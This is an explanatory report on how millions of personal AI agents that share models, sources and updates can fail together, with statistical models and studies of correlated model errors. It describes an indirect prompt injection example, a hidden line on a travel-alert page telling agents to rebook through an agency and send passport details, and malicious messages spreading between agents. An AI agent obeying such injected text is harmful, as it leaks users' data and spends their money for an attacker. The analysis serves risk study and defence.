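# Common-mode failures when millions of personal AI agents read the same sources

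## What personal agents share and how they can fail together

A personal AI agent is an AI system that reads information and acts for one user through accounts the user has connected, such as email, a calendar or a bank account. In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse and OpenAI launched one called Dots. Millions of people now use personal agents. Because the agents run on a small number of models and read many of the same web pages, one fault can cause a large share of them to fail on the same day.

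In reliability engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when many units fail at about the same time because of one shared cause, even if they don't influence one another. The idea comes from work on nuclear plants and aircraft. Agents can also fail together in other ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

### From a travel alert to a new ticket

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often to reach a set goal. The agents they study pair a large language model with software that supplies tools, memory and ways of communicating. A personal agent has the same parts. Take a user who is flying to Lisbon on Thursday and has asked an agent to keep the trip on track. The agent might work like this:

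1. On a schedule, or when an email arrives, the agent's software searches for news about the flight and the airport.
2. The search returns a travel alert: a strike will close the airport on Thursday. A tool fetches the page and reduces it to plain text.
3. The software joins that text to the user's instructions and to notes from earlier sessions, and passes everything to the model as one long input.
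4. The model outputs a next step, such as a search for Wednesday flights. The software runs the search, adds the results to the input and calls the model again, until the model outputs a booking.
5. The agent asks the user to approve the payment.
6. The agent signs in to the airline's site, changes the ticket, pays the difference and emails the hotel.

Products on sale already do most of this. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots agents keep working after the user closes the app, and that US subscribers can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Dots can also sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

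The approval request is a good safeguard when an agent misreads an accurate page, but a much weaker one when the page itself is false. A user who sees "Airport closed Thursday, move to Wednesday for €60?" knows no more than the agent does and would have to check the alert elsewhere.

The third step also creates a security problem, because the user's wishes and the text of a stranger's web page enter the model together. Indirect prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The alert page might contain a line, invisible to human readers, directing AI assistants to rebook through a particular agency and send it the traveller's passport details. An agent misled by a false alert still works toward its user's goal, but one that follows an injected instruction works toward the attacker's. Meta has tried to limit the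 damage in Muse by displaying approval cards outside the chat and stripping sensitive information from email connectors, according to ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026), a summary of a newsletter article.

### How many people use Muse and Dots

Meta published *Introducing Muse* (2026) on 8 September. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days and that 30% of US users were still using the app after seven days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). In October, Meta reported over 10 million users, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who had set up a Muse were using it daily, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).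 If both figures count the same people, Muse had roughly 2.5 million daily users. That fits with internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse a prompt each week and more than 4 million were using it in some way.

For a shared fault, the daily and weekly figures matter more than the downloads, since an abandoned agent probably won't rebook anything. These figures may still miss some activity, because an agent with a standing task can read and act on days when its owner doesn't open the app. A fault could also affect sizeable purchases. Zuckerberg said that among engaged users who had bought things through Muse, more than a quarter spent over $200 per purchase on average.

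OpenAI's figures give only a rough upper limit on the number of Dots users. The company told reporters that ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. Dots come with the paid plans listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so they probably have well under 100 million users, especially as most subscribers to the $20 plan gained access only on 2 December. Both companies want many more users, and Zuckerberg said that Meta was building capacity to serve over a billion people within the next few years.

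### The layers that agents share

The Lisbon booking passed through several layers that other people's agents also use. The outermost layer is the source, which is a page, feed or database that many agents read. A forged alert on a popular travel site would reach every agent that reads the site, whichever company made the agent, but it would not reach agents that check only the airline's own notices.

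Most agents find such pages through a search index, the database that a search tool consults. A fault in the index can lead agents to a bad page they would otherwise never have found. It can also hide a good page. If the index drops the airport's denial, for example, agents will find the forgery but nothing that contradicts it. When two providers rent the same index, its faults can affect both providers' users.

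A page that triggers a weakness in a model affects every agent that runs on that model and reads the page. Muse uses Meta's own Muse Spark model, according to ClawBeat. OpenAI has made Dots slightly more varied, mainly to save computing power. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system that sends different tasks to different OpenAI models, so a flaw in only one of them would affect only some of a user's tasks. But switching models may not remove the flaw. Reid and colleagues point out that models from different companies often share training data, basic design and training methods, and so can share blind spots.

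Personal agents also share tools and add-ons. Muse makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts. Other services also use Plaid, so a fault in the connector could affect people who have never used an agent, but not Muse users who never linked an account. A website can also block an agent for all its users at once. ClawBeat reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its site soon after the launch, which affected every Muse user who wanted to shop there.

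The provider's infrastructure is the simplest shared point of failure. Each Muse runs in an isolated virtual machine on Meta's servers, which should help keep a problem in one user's session from affecting another's. This isolation doesn't protect against an outage of the servers themselves, which would stop every Muse.

Finally, the agents share an update schedule. OpenAI began running Dots tasks on GPT-6.1 Terra in November and released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, later the same month. A bad update can introduce a fault into every agent that receives it, including those that worked well the day before, and it spreads as fast as the company sends it out. Reid and colleagues therefore advise testing an agent again after every update.

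A monoculture is a population whose members depend on the same or very similar models, tools or software. It is a standing condition that makes one kind of event, a common-mode failure, more likely. Reid and colleagues say that using one base model for all agents is the status quo because variety costs money and loses the convenience of standard parts.

### Where the term comes from

Safety engineers protect a reactor by duplicating its equipment. If a plant has three shutdown channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion demands. But if a shared fault, such as a badly calibrated type of sensor, also disables all three once in 100,000 demands, they fail together about ten thousand times as often. Adding a fourth channel with the same sensor would not help, because the same fault would disable it too.

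In February 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee that advised the US government on reactor safety, warned that a common cause could disable a reactor's protection system and prevent an emergency shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts his warning and a 1958 accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho that followed the failure of a common system. At the time of Epler's warning, prominent nuclear scientists were publicly comparing the chance of a serious reactor accident to that of an airliner crashing into Yankee Stadium during a World Series game. A decade later, *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) drew on the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that engineers generally had difficulty assessing how much such failures reduced the reliability of backup systems.

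Software made common-mode failures a greater concern, since two copies of a program contain the same bugs. Wyman and Johnson wrote in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that digital controls had heightened this concern in the nuclear industry. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp surveyed past accidents, standards and civil aircraft programmes. They found that engineers recognise the problem but have no preferred way of protecting against it.

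The terminology has never quite settled. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, refers to multiple component failures "from shared root causes", while a *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety* complained that people use "common-cause failure" to mean different things. The category in *Item C-13* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first covered identical components in nearly identical conditions, and later included "domino effect" failures, in which one breakdown leads to the next. For agents it is better to keep the narrow meaning, because domino failures need a different remedy.

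The analogy with reactors is imperfect, because backup channels all guard one plant, while a million personal agents serve a million people and nobody installed them as spares for one another. Still, the NRC looks for groups of components that might fail together by asking whether they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and all the Muses in the world are similar in all four. People also rely on agents failing independently, without noticing that they do. An airline's call centre can cope with mistaken rebookings if they arrive a few at a time, and a doubtful user may ask a second agent whether the strike is real. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that this second opinion can be worthless because agents with the same flaw give the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation to an observer.

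### Telling one kind of joint failure from another

A large number of agents will produce many failures even without a common cause. If a million agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of botching a task on a given day, independently of one another, about 1,000 will fail, and the daily count will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that all million fail together on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. The long-run average and each user's risk are the same, but an airline that could staff for 1,000 failures a day would be overwhelmed by a million at once.

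The forged travel alert is a common-mode failure of this second sort. A million agents read it, treat it as true and rebook their users for Wednesday. This would happen even if the agents had no links to one another and no information about one another. The actual number may be lower, since some agents never see the page and others may check it against the airport's site. As Wednesday's flights fill up and fares rise, agents that never saw the forgery may also react.

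The false news could also travel in a message that each agent forwards to the agents of its user's friends. That is a cascade, a failure or belief that spreads from agent to agent because later ones react to earlier ones. A cascade starts small and grows, so there is some time to catch it, and cutting the links between agents stops it. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from a factory, in which one agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the production schedule, and the logistics agent books trucks, though only the first agent misread anything. By contrast, in their invented bank, five fraud-detection agents built from one base model all miss the same new trick without passing anything to each other. The two mechanisms can combine, since a message that fools one agent will probably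 fool the next if both run on the same model.

The third case, a synchronised response, involves no mistake. Many agents take the same action at once, and each action is sensible alone but the combined effect is harmful. For example, if a bank really is weak, a million agents might read the same accurate report and move their users' savings elsewhere. Each user is better off for having left early, but together the withdrawals may bring down a bank that could have survived. Better models would not prevent this and might make it happen faster. A real bank run usually involves some cascade as well, because depositors also react to seeing others leave.

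A provider outage is also a common-mode failure, but unlike the forged alert, it stops all the agents without giving them false information. The user bound for Lisbon hears nothing about a real strike. An outage is at least easy to notice, whereas a million rebookings based on a forged alert can look like good service until somebody telephones the airport. When service returns, the airlines face a synchronised surge of requests if every agent resumes its backlog in the same minute.

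### Why the evidence has to come from several places

Each kind of evidence covers part of this picture. Mathematical models can show how much shared failure matters for a population, but they need the degree of sharing as an input. Researchers can measure it by giving many AI models the same questions, though answering a test question differs from carrying out a task such as changing a ticket. Experiments with poisoned pages show whether an agent falls for them, but usually not how many agents would read such a page. Agents in simulated populations react to one another, but in environments the researchers invented. Incident reports come from real use, but mostly from people who noticed a problem, and they rarely include how many agents received the same input without harm. Market crashes, rumours and software outages have happened at full scale, but mostly without AI agents.

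Reid and colleagues recommend convergent evidence, which combines several methods with different weaknesses, and testing in stages from simulation towards real use. Their advice is for an organisation that controls all of its agents, but no single organisation controls Muse, Dots and the web pages they read. A direct test would need a million agents with real accounts and one convincing forgery, and it would cause the harm it was meant to measure.

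## Mathematical models of failures that occur together

Suppose each of a million personal agents has a 1% chance of failing at some daily task, so 10,000 fail on an average day. If the agents have even a tiny tendency to fail together, the number of failures varies much more from day to day.

### How a small correlation adds up

Let n be the number of agents and p the chance that a given agent fails on a given day. Each agent scores 1 on a day when it fails and 0 otherwise, so the number of failures is the sum of the scores. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, measures the typical distance from the mean. One agent's score has a variance of p(1 − p).

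To get the variance of the sum, add up the n individual variances and then add a covariance for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Covariance measures how far two scores move together. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. So:

Variance of the number of failures = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

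If the million agents are independent, the square bracket equals 1, the variance is 9,900 and the standard deviation is about 100. If ρ is 0.01, any two agents are only weakly linked. When one fails, the chance that the other fails on the same day rises from 1% to just under 2%. But the bracket is now about 10,001, so the standard deviation rises about a hundredfold, to about 9,950, while the mean stays at 10,000.

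This happens because a million agents form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair adds a little covariance. A small test would not reveal the effect, because among ten agents a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation by only about 4%.

### The risk floor and the effective number

Dividing the number of failures by n gives the share of agents that fail. Its variance is:

p(1 − p)[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

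The first term in the bracket shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't, so a very large population is left with ρp(1 − p), the risk floor. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for AI agents that trade in a market, using the size of each agent's trades instead of a yes-or-no failure. In the example of a million agents, the floor corresponds to a standard deviation of about one percentage point, which is as large as the failure rate, and it would be the same for ten million agents.

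The effective number of independent agents expresses this as a head count. It is the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as the average of the real population:

Effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-member committee whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. Its vote share is no steadier than that of about ten independent voters. The table applies the same formulas to a million agents that each fail 1% of the time.

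| Error correlation ρ | Chance that one agent fails if another has | Standard deviation of the number of failures | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01% | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 1.99% | 9,950 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 31,500 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 99,500 | 1 |

An effective number of 100 means that the million agents give no more protection against a bad day than 100 independent agents would. All million users can still lose money.

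### Different disasters with the same correlation

Populations with the same standard deviation can differ in how many agents fail on a bad day. In each of the three populations below, there are a million agents that each fail 1% of the time, the average correlation across pairs is 0.01, and the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 9,950.

| What the agents share | Failures on a good day | Failures on a bad day | How often bad days come |
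|---|---|---|---|
| A mild influence on every agent, such as an unreliable search index | 50 | 19,950 | One day in 2 |
| An old model version, used by 100,000 agents that all fail together | 9,000 | 109,000 | One day in 100 |
| A rare fault that makes every agent fail | 9,900 | 1,000,000 | One day in 9,900, or once in 27 years |

An airline could hire enough staff for the first population but not for the third. Ten years of records from the third population would probably contain no bad day, so an analyst would conclude that the agents fail independently.

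The second population also violates the common assumption that every pair of agents has the same correlation, because ρ is 1 for pairs within the block of 100,000 agents and 0 for all other pairs. The variance formula still holds with ρ averaged over all pairs, provided every agent fails equally often, but the average doesn't show that the correlation is confined to one block.

In Aksu's model of majority votes, shared circumstances set the accuracy of every member of a group on a given occasion, and the members then err independently. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that circumstances push each member's accuracy below one half. That chance is zero for the first population in the table and about 1 in 9,900 for the third. Both populations have the same ρ, so correlation alone doesn't determine how likely it is that most agents will fail at once.

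### Correlation from the model, the source and the user

An appendix by Ross and colleagues separates the effect of a shared model from that of a shared environment. It splits the part of each trading agent's behaviour that isn't a response to a mispriced asset into three components. Agents in the same model family share the first, all agents share the second because they face the same environment, and the third is specific to each agent.

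For personal agents, these correspond roughly to the model, the source and the user. A model family might tend to treat any official-looking notice as true. The forged travel alert belongs to the source. And one traveller may have told an agent never to change a flight without a phone call, while another has not. If M, S and U are the variances due to the model, the source and the user, the correlations are:

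Two agents on the same model family: (M + S)/(M + S + U)

Two agents on different families: S/(M + S + U)

The numerator of the second formula omits M because Ross and colleagues assume that different families' quirks are independent. It still includes S because both agents read the same page. Mixing model families therefore removes only the part of the correlation that comes from the model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model accounts for 20% of the variance, the source for 10% and the user for 70%. If everyone uses one model family, the correlation is 0.3 and the effective number is about 3.3. With two equally popular families, half of all pairs still share a family, so the average correlation is 0.1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.2 and the effective number is 5. Five equally popular families give about 7. The effective number can't exceed 10 however many families there are, because the source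 still contributes 0.1 to the correlation. If the source accounted for 20% and the model for 10%, the limit would be 5.

In the simulated market, the environmental component came mainly from the agents' identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or stock at about the same time. Misleading commentary that every agent read added a large disturbance to the same component.

The split is useful, but two of its assumptions fit personal agents badly. The first is that model families are independent. Reid and colleagues warn of blind spots that models from different companies share. A blind spot common to all families would behave like S in these formulas, and mixing families wouldn't remove it. The second is that the components add up, so the formulas have no term for failures that need a combination of causes. An indirect prompt injection needs both a page with a hidden instruction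 and a model weakness. If the instruction works on only one family, either cleaning the page or changing the model would prevent the failure.

Ross and colleagues note that when errors persist from one period to the next, the floor understates the long-run variation. A forged page that stays online for a week would cause such errors.

### An estimate for financial advice

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, puts numbers into a similar formula for AI agents that manage people's investments. The quantity that varies is an agent's view of how well each asset will do. Kohli's Proposition 1 needs three inputs:

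- H measures how concentrated the market for models is. It is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, and equals the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider.
- ρx is the share of the variation between models' views that is common to all providers. Kohli sets it at 0.48, on the basis of measurements by Ross and colleagues.
- h is the share of the variation in an agent's view that comes from the individual client. Kohli sets it at 0.4.

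Two agents on the same provider share the whole of the model's contribution to their views. Agents on different providers share only the fraction ρx. On average, then, a pair shares ρx + (1 − ρx)H of the model's contribution. That contribution makes up 1 − h of an agent's view, so the average correlation in a large population is:

(1 − h)[ρx + (1 − ρx)H]

The effective number is 1 divided by this correlation. For consumer chatbots, Kohli uses worldwide usage shares from September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% and the next four had 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0%. The squares of these shares add up to an H of 0.66. The correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49, and the effective number is about 2.0. The agents' average view therefore varies about as much as the average view of two independent investors, however many clients the agents serve.

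Businesses that build on AI models spread their spending more widely. Three providers had 40%, 27% and 21% of it in December 2025, which puts H at about 0.28 and the effective number at 2.7. If no two agents shared a provider, H would be 0, but the effective number would still be only 3.5 because the part common to all models would remain. Kohli checked the formula by simulating 1,500 agents over 4,000 periods and got 1.98 for the consumer case, against a predicted 2.01. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether the inputs are right.

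The effective number depends most on h, which is also the least certain input. Kohli has data behind H and ρx but cites no measurement for h, and tries values from 0.2 to 0.9 elsewhere in the paper. At consumer concentration, that range moves the effective number from about 1.5 to about 12, while perfect provider diversity would only raise it from 2.0 to 3.5. How much a user's own circumstances shape an agent's behaviour probably depends on the task. They may have little effect on how an agent responds to a forged closure notice, but a large effect on which restaurant it chooses.

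The result doesn't carry over directly to failures, either. If agents' views follow a bell curve, an agent fails when its view falls in the worst 1%, and two agents' views have a correlation of 0.5, then both fail about 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.12, so the effective number is about 8 instead of 2. But Kohli acknowledges that shared retrieval sources, which the model leaves out, may also make language models correlated. For agents that all read one poisoned page, the effective number could be lower than the formula gives.

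A low effective number also needn't lead to a crash. In Kohli's simulations, market-wide selling didn't increase with provider concentration.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

All the models so far involve agents that sometimes err together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm without any shock, even if the algorithm is better than what it replaces.

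In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

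The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking is better on average than the second candidate on that same ranking. This makes an independent ranking useful to the firm that hires second. The second is that a firm does better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately, because the rival is then more likely to pass over a good candidate.

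The proof works by adjusting the algorithm's accuracy:

1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own recruiters, because of the first condition.
2. Now make the algorithm nearly perfect. Both firms want it, whatever the other does.
3. Somewhere in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm must be indifferent between the two methods.
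4. At that point, both firms using the algorithm gives the same total value as one firm hiring first with a ranking as good as its recruiters' and the other hiring second, with its own recruiters, after a rival that used the algorithm.
5. By the second condition, the firm hiring second would do better if its rival had also used recruiters. So the total would be higher if neither firm used the algorithm.

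If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither had it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make every driver's journey slower.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models the paper covers, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

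| The firm's method | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both choose it, each gets 1.236 instead of 1.241. The loss is small, and in this example it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is better than that, both firms gain from sharing it. Under the theorem's conditions, a harmful range always exists, but it may be narrow.

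Personal agents could face the same problem when their users compete for something scarce. If two people ask for the best available flat and their agents use the same ranking, the second person gets the flat ranked second, without an independent assessment of the flats that remain. The result doesn't apply to things that aren't scarce, such as news summaries, because one user's choice takes nothing from another.

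### What a common shock does to the worst days

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) measure bad days, which the standard deviation can hide, using expected shortfall. This is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper gives only their own views.

In a basic model, each agent suffers some harm of its own, averaging 0.15 units. In 3% of periods, a common shock, such as a bad model update, adds 1 unit of harm for every agent. The average harm per agent is therefore 0.18. In a large population, the agents' individual harms average out, so the worst 5% of periods are the 3% with a shock and another 2% without one. Three-fifths of these periods have a shock, so the expected shortfall, which is the average harm per agent across them, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75. This is more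 than four times the overall average, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. Without the shock, expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the population grew.

However, expected shortfall depends on the chosen cut-off. In the population where all agents fail together once in 27 years, that failure adds only about 0.002 to the average over the worst 5% of days, if the harm again equals 1 unit per agent. A regulator concerned about such a failure would have to examine it separately.

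Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents respond to one another. If each agent passes on 60% of the average harm among its peers, the expected shortfall rises from 0.75 to 1.875. A constant response like this magnifies a common shock but can't create one. But agents that rely more on one another under stress can produce joint losses without sharing a model or a source. In one example, 3% of periods are stressful, and the agents pass on 60% of their peers' harm in those periods and 10% in normal ones. The expected shortfall is then 0.292, compared with an average harm of 0.173.

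The calculations are exact, but Nagaraj and Lee chose all of the input numbers to illustrate the structure. They consider the problem of estimating realistic values largely unsolved. The chance of a common shock is especially hard to estimate, because the whole record may contain only one population-wide event or none.

### When a compromise spreads between agents

Nagaraj and Lee also model a cascade that starts with one compromised agent. In their random network, each agent has c links on average and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. The result depends on the product β = cq, which is roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects early in the cascade.

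If β is below 1, the compromise dies out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, the compromise can reach a fraction S of the population, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). A small change in how easily agents trust one another can move β across this threshold. Suppose every agent can message 20 others. If 4% of recipients act on a malicious message, β is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. If 6% act on it, β is 1.2 and an outbreak that takes off reaches 31% of all agents. At a β of 2, it reaches about 80%.

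A population can also cross the threshold through two channels that are each below it. For example, if a technical exploit has a β of 0.8 and a persuasive message that one agent sends to another has a β of 0.4, their combined β is 1.2. This assumes that an agent persuaded by the message also passes on the exploit. If it passes on only the message, the larger β determines the outcome, and at 0.8 the outbreak dies out.

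Real networks aren't random in this way. People's agents would mostly exchange messages with the agents of friends, colleagues and shops, and a few agents might have thousands of links. The paper treats the existence of a threshold, but not its exact position, as robust to these details.

### Why a larger population attracts attackers

An attack on a product may become more likely because more people use it, unlike an accident. Nagaraj and Lee compare attacking a single user or firm, which yields a fixed gain, with attacking something that all K agents share, such as a model. The shared target is harder to attack, and the attacker runs a greater risk of being identified. But the gain grows with K while the difficulty and the risk don't, so above some number of agents the shared target is the better choice. In their numerical example, that number is 4.7 for an attacker who mainly wants to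 cause damage and 35.8 for one who wants profit and fears punishment.

The attacker can also put in more effort as the prize grows. Nagaraj and Lee make the chance of a successful common attack proportional to K, starting at 0.05% for a single agent. The expected shortfall per agent rises from 0.16 with one agent to 0.75 with 60 and a maximum of 1.15 with 100. Each new agent in this model increases the risk for all the others, whereas adding agents in the earlier model simply did not reduce it.

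These population sizes have no practical meaning, since they depend on arbitrary units of cost and gain. The direction of the effect depends on the assumption that the gain grows with the population and the cost doesn't. That seems reasonable for a forged page, which costs the same to write whether a thousand or a million agents read it. It is less convincing for theft, because moving money out of a million accounts without being stopped takes far more work than emptying one. A provider with more users can also afford better security. An attacker who only wants disruption doesn't have to collect any money, so the argument is strongest for sabotage.

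## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

Most estimates of the error correlation ρ come from giving many AI models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. This research grew out of a concern about fairness. Kleinberg and Raghavan noted that if all employers use one screening algorithm, an applicant it undervalues may be rejected by all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) called this "outcome homogenization" and proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will tend to fail the same people. In the paper's tests, shared training data reliably had this effect. The results for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models adapted to particular tasks, were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation.

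A follow-up study led by Connor Toups examined nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same input more often than the baseline predicted, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). When one company's system improved, this mostly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

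### Four measures of shared error

Suppose that models A and B each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and each gets 200 wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 100 |

If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 40 questions, or 20% of 20%. Here both are wrong on 100. Suppose also that they choose the same wrong option on 60 of those. Researchers could describe this overlap in several ways:

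| Measure | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure | 10% | 100 of 1,000 questions |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.375 | (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 |
| Agreement when both err | 60% | 60 of 100, against 33% for random choices among three wrong options |
| CAPA | 0.31 | (0.760 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. CAPA starts with the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong (76% here). It then subtracts the 65.3% expected from independent models with the same accuracy and divides the difference by its largest possible value. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice.

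The measures can change independently. If A and B always chose different wrong options, agreement when both err would fall to zero, but ρ would stay at 0.375. Two excellent models could also give the same answer every time both err, but both err on only one question in 1,000. An airline would care about both how often models fail together and how often they then give the same answer, since a million travellers wrongly rebooked for Wednesday are a bigger problem than a million spread across the week.

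### Shared wrong answers across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate.

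On HELM, a pair's agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same developer, but over 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore share more of their wrong answers than two average models from one company.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score résumés for real job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. But some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates whom competent recruiters would also have turned down.

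Goel and colleagues tested whether errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA, their measure of how similar two models' errors are, rose with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also found that similar errors weaken second opinions. Nine models judged the answers of 39 models without seeing the answer key, and they gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model's accuracy was 41% and Llama's was 51%. A traveller who asks a second agent to check the first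 may get a similarly overgenerous verdict.

### How many independent opinions a group contains

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6.

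All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas judges with independent errors would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Changing the prompt and the randomness of the answers made little difference.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the full set.

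Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on answers to questions about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. That equivalent number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 in markets of five to 40 agents. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent answering alone.

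Begin and colleagues traced part of this similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people or a scoring system prefer. This training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in one series of models with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion. These models are small by current standards, and each question had two options. Using questions about misconceptions may also have inflated the correlations, since many models will have learned the same popular errors.

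The highest error correlations between different companies' models come from forecasting, but they are hard to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. The average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

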